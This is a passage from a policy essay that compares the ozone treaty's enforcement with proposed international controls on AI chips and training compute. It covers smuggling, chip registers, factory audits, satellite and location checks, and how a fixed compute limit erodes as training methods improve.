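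Smuggled chips give customs officers far less cargo to find than smuggled CFCs did. CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would fill 17,500 servers weighing around 2,400 tonnes, about an eighth of the 20,000 tonnes of CFCs that smugglers probably moved each year in the mid-1990s. Chips should be easier to trace, though, because sales records cover nearly every one, whereas CFC-12 from different factories was almost impossible to tell apart once it was in a cylinder.

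Demand for AI chips also differs from demand for CFCs. Drivers needed CFC refills until their cars wore out, so shutting down a smuggling route left them short within a few years. AI chips are not used up, so a data centre can keep training models on the smuggled chips it already has. A compute agreement would need to stop most smuggled chips before delivery or be able to find them afterwards.

Buyers come back for more chips because new models need more computing power and newer chips are faster. This repeat demand would matter less under a limit like the draft's, since old chips would be enough to break it.

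Chips also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the job 220 times in 54 days. That is about one fault a year for every 11 chips, although not every fault means a dead chip. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 12,500 chips would have more than 1,100 faults a year.

A ban on repairs and spare parts would slowly wear down such a cluster, but some repairs would probably continue despite the ban. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and one said it repaired up to 500 a month.

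A customer in China can use a chip abroad over the internet, whereas refrigerant smugglers had to bring the gas to the machine that needed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips abroad. If the rule works, some of those companies may turn to smugglers.

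### Thin enforcement and Nvidia's position

BIS had about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year for all its work, which includes policing many exports besides chips. That budget was less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. CNAS has reported that a single BIS officer abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which prosecutors say most of those servers passed.

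Much of the checking therefore falls to companies, and Nvidia, which has the most information, has mixed incentives. It gets paid when it sells a chip to a distributor or server maker, whether or not the chip later goes to China. It risks penalties and tighter rules if its customers break the law, but smuggling doesn't reduce its sales the way it reduced DuPont's.

Nvidia has changed its public position on chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

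Huang maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He lists new measures, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls, and Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggling. He argues that no company can stop smuggling alone. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

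Senators from both parties pressed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating. McGuire, drawing on New York Times reporting, lists several warning signs. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company and about three weeks after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

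Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One seller's refusal does little if others can still supply the buyer. Under the ozone treaty's licensing system, a government could refuse a permit no matter which company was selling, and the November rule now gives BIS that power over most advanced chips going to Singapore.

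McGuire calls the affair a "massive compliance failure" and wants investigators to trace how many chips went to which data centres. He also expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

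## Which ozone controls would work on AI chips

Most of the ozone treaty's controls have a counterpart for chips. A compute agreement would also have an advantage over today's American export rules, because the buyer's government would help enforce it. But the agreement would have to meet a much higher standard than the ozone treaty, which succeeded even though smugglers were moving thousands of tonnes a year. A single hidden cluster could break a limit on AI training.

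### How much leakage each treaty can stand

Each additional tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage. Smugglers probably sold around 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1990s, and countries reported producing about 160,000 tonnes in 1997. If governments had cut that production to 20,000 tonnes, all for the black market, they would still have prevented seven-eighths of the damage it caused. Similarly, the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China slowed the ozone layer's recovery but did not undo the cuts made elsewhere.

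Harm from a banned AI model doesn't add up in this way. Developers can train the model on one cluster that inspectors miss, however many others the inspectors have found, and then copy the file as often as they like.

The necessary cluster is small. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s train with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so each chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Reaching the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP then takes

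10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 11,700 chip-days

The time falls in proportion to the number of chips:

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 140,000 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 8 days |

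Every duration in the table would be two and a half times as long if the chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40% of full speed.

The last row is CNAS's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China in 2024. A developer would need about 390 chips, or 0.3% of that number, to reach the ceiling within a month. Stopping 99% of smuggled CFCs would nearly solve a customs service's problem, but stopping 99% of these chips would have left 1,400, enough to reach the ceiling in just over eight days.

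This comparison makes the agreement look more fragile than it is. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so someone would have to gather enough of them in one place and find people able to train a large model. Crossing the ceiling once would not be a catastrophe, since DeepSeek-R1 used four times the ceiling's compute and people already run it. If the danger starts near 10^26 FLOP, a secret project would need 10,000 chips for four months to reach it. For now, then, inspectors could miss some clusters of a few hundred chips without the agreement failing, but they would have to find nearly every cluster of several thousand.

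### Five controls and their counterparts

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how ready they are. The top rating is for methods that already work. The second is for "near-term" methods, which need engineering but no new science, and the third is for methods that require R&D and have no working prototype. The lowest rating is for ideas that nobody yet knows how to build.

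| Ozone control | Chip counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for every shipment | Register of individual chips | Near-term, though officials can already search trade data for suspicious routes |
| Prior consent between governments | Approval of every transfer | Needs the register but no new technology |
| Audits of chemical plants | Monitoring of chip and memory factories | Partly ready; full production control is near-term |
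| Destruction records | Certified scrapping | Inspectors could start now |
| Air sampling | Satellite, heat and power evidence | Ready for large sites, poor for small ones |

Ansari doesn't rate transfer approval or scrapping separately, so those two entries rest on his ratings of registers and physical inspections.

### Registers, transfers and scrap

A CFC permit covered a quantity of gas, whereas a chip register would track each chip from factory to scrapyard. Ansari thinks governments could build such a register soon, partly because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres.

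Serial numbers on labels would not be enough, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled auditors with dummy servers. The H100 allows a better test because Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip during manufacture, and the chip can use them to sign messages. In principle, an inspector could send every chip a random number and check its signed reply against the register. A dummy could not answer unless someone had connected it to the real chip elsewhere.

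The draft's transfer rules are stricter than the ozone treaty's voluntary prior-consent system. The sending and receiving governments would have to get the technical body's approval and coordinate the route, custody and receipt. Inspectors could watch the transfer.

Small purchases are the weak point. Chips outside the larger clusters need no registration, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone is collecting them. Scher and colleagues do not expect many such chips. But a buyer who acquired 16 chips in each of 63 places would have about 1,000, enough to reach the ceiling in 12 days. Registering every sale, which the draft mentions but does not adopt, would make this much harder.

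Scrapping also leaves little room for error. The draft would require officials to certify the destruction of old chips and forbid owners to sell parts without permission. If the world's 20 million or so chips last five years on average, owners will scrap 4 million a year. If one in 10,000 of those left the scrapyard in working order, 400 would go missing each year, enough to exceed the ceiling within a month.

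### Chip and memory factories

The biggest advantage chips have over CFCs is that their factories are easier to monitor. Small unregistered plants in China could make CFC-11, but no small workshop can make an H100. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory.

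The draft would have inspectors follow production through every stage, from making the memory and processors to testing, packaging and assembling them. It cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain factories and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. A gate check works for missiles, but a worker could carry a chip out in a bag, so inspectors would need to count chips inside the plant.

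Inspectors could check AI chip production with a method from the CFC closures, when inspectors compared a plant's deliveries of raw materials, such as carbon tetrachloride, with its recorded output. For AI chips, they would track high-bandwidth memory. If each chip needs five stacks of memory and a packaging plant receives 500,000 stacks, the plant should produce about 100,000 chips. If it reports 97,000 good chips and 3,000 rejects, inspectors would need to see the rejects, because 3,000 working chips could reach the agreement's compute ceiling in four days.

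Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that this kind of tracking would be technically sufficient today. If it failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that matter. Their analysis does not cover legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That last problem is serious because the United States would need to trust inspections of Chinese chip factories, which have strong reasons to keep their methods secret.

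The supply chain may also become less concentrated. Ansari warns that governments could lose control of manufacturing before controls built into chips arrive. Meters that count a chip's operations, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so an effort that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

### Power, heat and satellites

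Unlike CFC-11, the heat from a data centre leaves no lasting trace in the air, so observers have to look in the right place at the right time.

Large sites are still hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones.

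A cluster of 1,000 AI chips has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for small clusters, because their steady demand resembles that of many ordinary businesses. Even at 10 megawatts, investigators would have to distinguish AI sites from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

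These limits come mostly from one open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. That is far more computation than the agreement could safely miss, and a developer could finish it before anyone had agreed on what a satellite picture showed.

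An agreement would therefore rely heavily on informers. The Environmental Investigation Agency identified Chinese foam makers by talking to traders, and technicians who install AI clusters might provide similar leads. The draft would protect whistleblowers and let members demand inspections of suspicious sites.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a message. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance:

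maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested.

Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term. He cites an estimate that it would need a few dozen servers and cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A more tamper-resistant version built into the hardware still requires R&D.

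The obvious way to defeat a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The register would then show only that the chip had stopped reporting, and an inspector would have to find out in person whether it had been smuggled, broken or switched off. Engineers could instead design chips to stop working if they failed to report. This would give whoever controlled the system power over other countries' data centres, and many governments would refuse to buy such chips.

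Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could require location checks on exported chips. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion.

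Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits as that mechanism instead of a location check. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so owners cannot prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support that criticism.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster plans a stricter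 bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

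Experience with the act would be useful for a compute agreement, but the act covers only chips in foreign countries. China would be very unlikely to accept a system in which American officials tracked its chips while chips in the United States went unchecked. Both governments would need access to the tracking results, and probably to the software.

### Renting, reuse and the chips already sold

Three features of chips have no real equivalent in the ozone treaty. The first is that a customer can use them from another country. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor rented chips at the data centre, wherever the customer was, so they would need to distinguish training a model from running one.

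Software can already identify training runs fairly well by looking at power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to deceive the software. Suppose it checks 100 training runs and 9,900 other jobs, and misjudges 5% of each. It would catch 95 of the training runs but also raise 495 false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate each alarm or ask the operator to rerun part of the job.

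Customers could also split a training run between providers. RAND researchers calculated that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each would be just small enough to escape the draft's reporting rule. Data centres in different countries would need to share records to spot the pattern.

Training across distant sites is also getting easier. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the draft's ceiling. Nobody has shown that this method works for frontier models, but it makes a rule based on closely linked clusters less reliable.

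The second difference is that chips can be reused. A garage could put a smuggled pound of CFC-12 into only one car, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 31 training runs a year at the ceiling. Finding the cluster late would still be worthwhile, though the developers might already have trained the model they wanted.

The third difference is the number of chips already in private hands. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That figure reflects gaps in public records, so it is a poor measure of how many chips people have smuggled or hidden. But inspectors would have to search for those chips when an agreement began, and location checks on new chips would not help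 find them.

Large stocks of CFCs also existed in warehouses and old machines, and they shrank as people used them. Hidden chips would wear out as well. If factory controls kept new chips from being added to the hidden stock, inspectors would have fewer to find each year. That would make the agreement safer over time if algorithms weren't also improving.

### How a fixed limit erodes

Scher and colleagues assume that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated a gain of about sixfold. The difference grows quickly:

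| Years after the start | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

After 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one, a permitted run would match what a run of 10^26 FLOP can do today.

That level matters because it is close to the frontier. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

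His figures are a problem for the looser proposals. Of the four draft agreements with numerical ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been at less than a tenth of that ceiling, though both drafts would also require licences from 10^25 FLOP and cap how fast a cluster can run. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP looked extremely strict in 2025, but frontier models now seem closer to it than outsiders had thought.

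Efficiency gains also help anyone with a hidden cluster. If a fifth of the hidden chips broke each year while each remaining chip became three times as useful, the cluster's total capability would still grow 2.4-fold a year, or 4.8-fold at the sixfold rate. After two and a half years at the threefold rate, or about a year and a half at the sixfold rate, one H100 could do what 16 do now.

These rates might not continue under an agreement. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A ban on large training runs would therefore slow the search for better methods, but nobody knows by how much.

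The original training run is also only part of what makes a model capable. Developers can improve an existing model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to Ansari. For DeepSeek-R1, that would be under 4 × 10^22 FLOP, within the draft's limit of 10^23 for older models. They can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, or use more computing power for each question a finished model answers.

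### Lowering the limit

One response is to tighten the limit regularly, as the ozone treaty's members did when they adjusted their timetable. The draft allows this, and it would also let the technical body test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Those tests could show whether smaller runs were producing more capable models, much as the ozone treaty's scientific assessments showed members whether their cuts were working.

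The ozone treaty's members adjusted its controls six times in almost four decades, but a compute agreement might need an adjustment every year. To hold capabilities steady against a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, members would have to cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The United States and China would both have to agree to each lasting cut. If the cuts were automatic and members could suspend them only by a joint decision, no single country could block them by doing nothing.

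Existing laws offer little help as a model. The EU's AI Act lets officials update its compute threshold but gives no formula for doing so, and one group of researchers has recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold may be reasonable for a law that decides which companies have extra paperwork, but an agreement meant to hold AI capabilities down has to lower its limit.

A falling limit would eventually reach home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and say it would be wrong to try. Adjustments could keep an agreement working for several more years, but by themselves they could not sustain one meant to last decades.

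### Restricting research

The draft would also slow the progress itself by restricting research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would either ban a line of research or allow it under supervision. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted.

This would deal with sudden jumps in progress, which yearly adjustments can't. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold by itself. A similar discovery could suddenly make an agreed limit too high.

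The most practical objection is that inspectors cannot track ideas the way they count chips. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes monitoring them more feasible than it sounds. These measures might stop most open publication and commercial research, but a government could still keep a small team working in secret.

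Critics also object that a state could abuse the power to question researchers and suppress papers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. This will persuade only those who think superintelligence is close. In the United States, a ban could also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

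One milder precedent is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with DNA. But the biologists restricted only particular experiments while their field moved ahead, whereas AI researchers would have to give up much of the work that their field rewards most.

The draft would also let people keep using existing models, which could help them find better training methods. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. If stronger models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which is harder than monitoring training. Models have improved greatly since then, so an agreement signed now would probably need that monitoring from the start.
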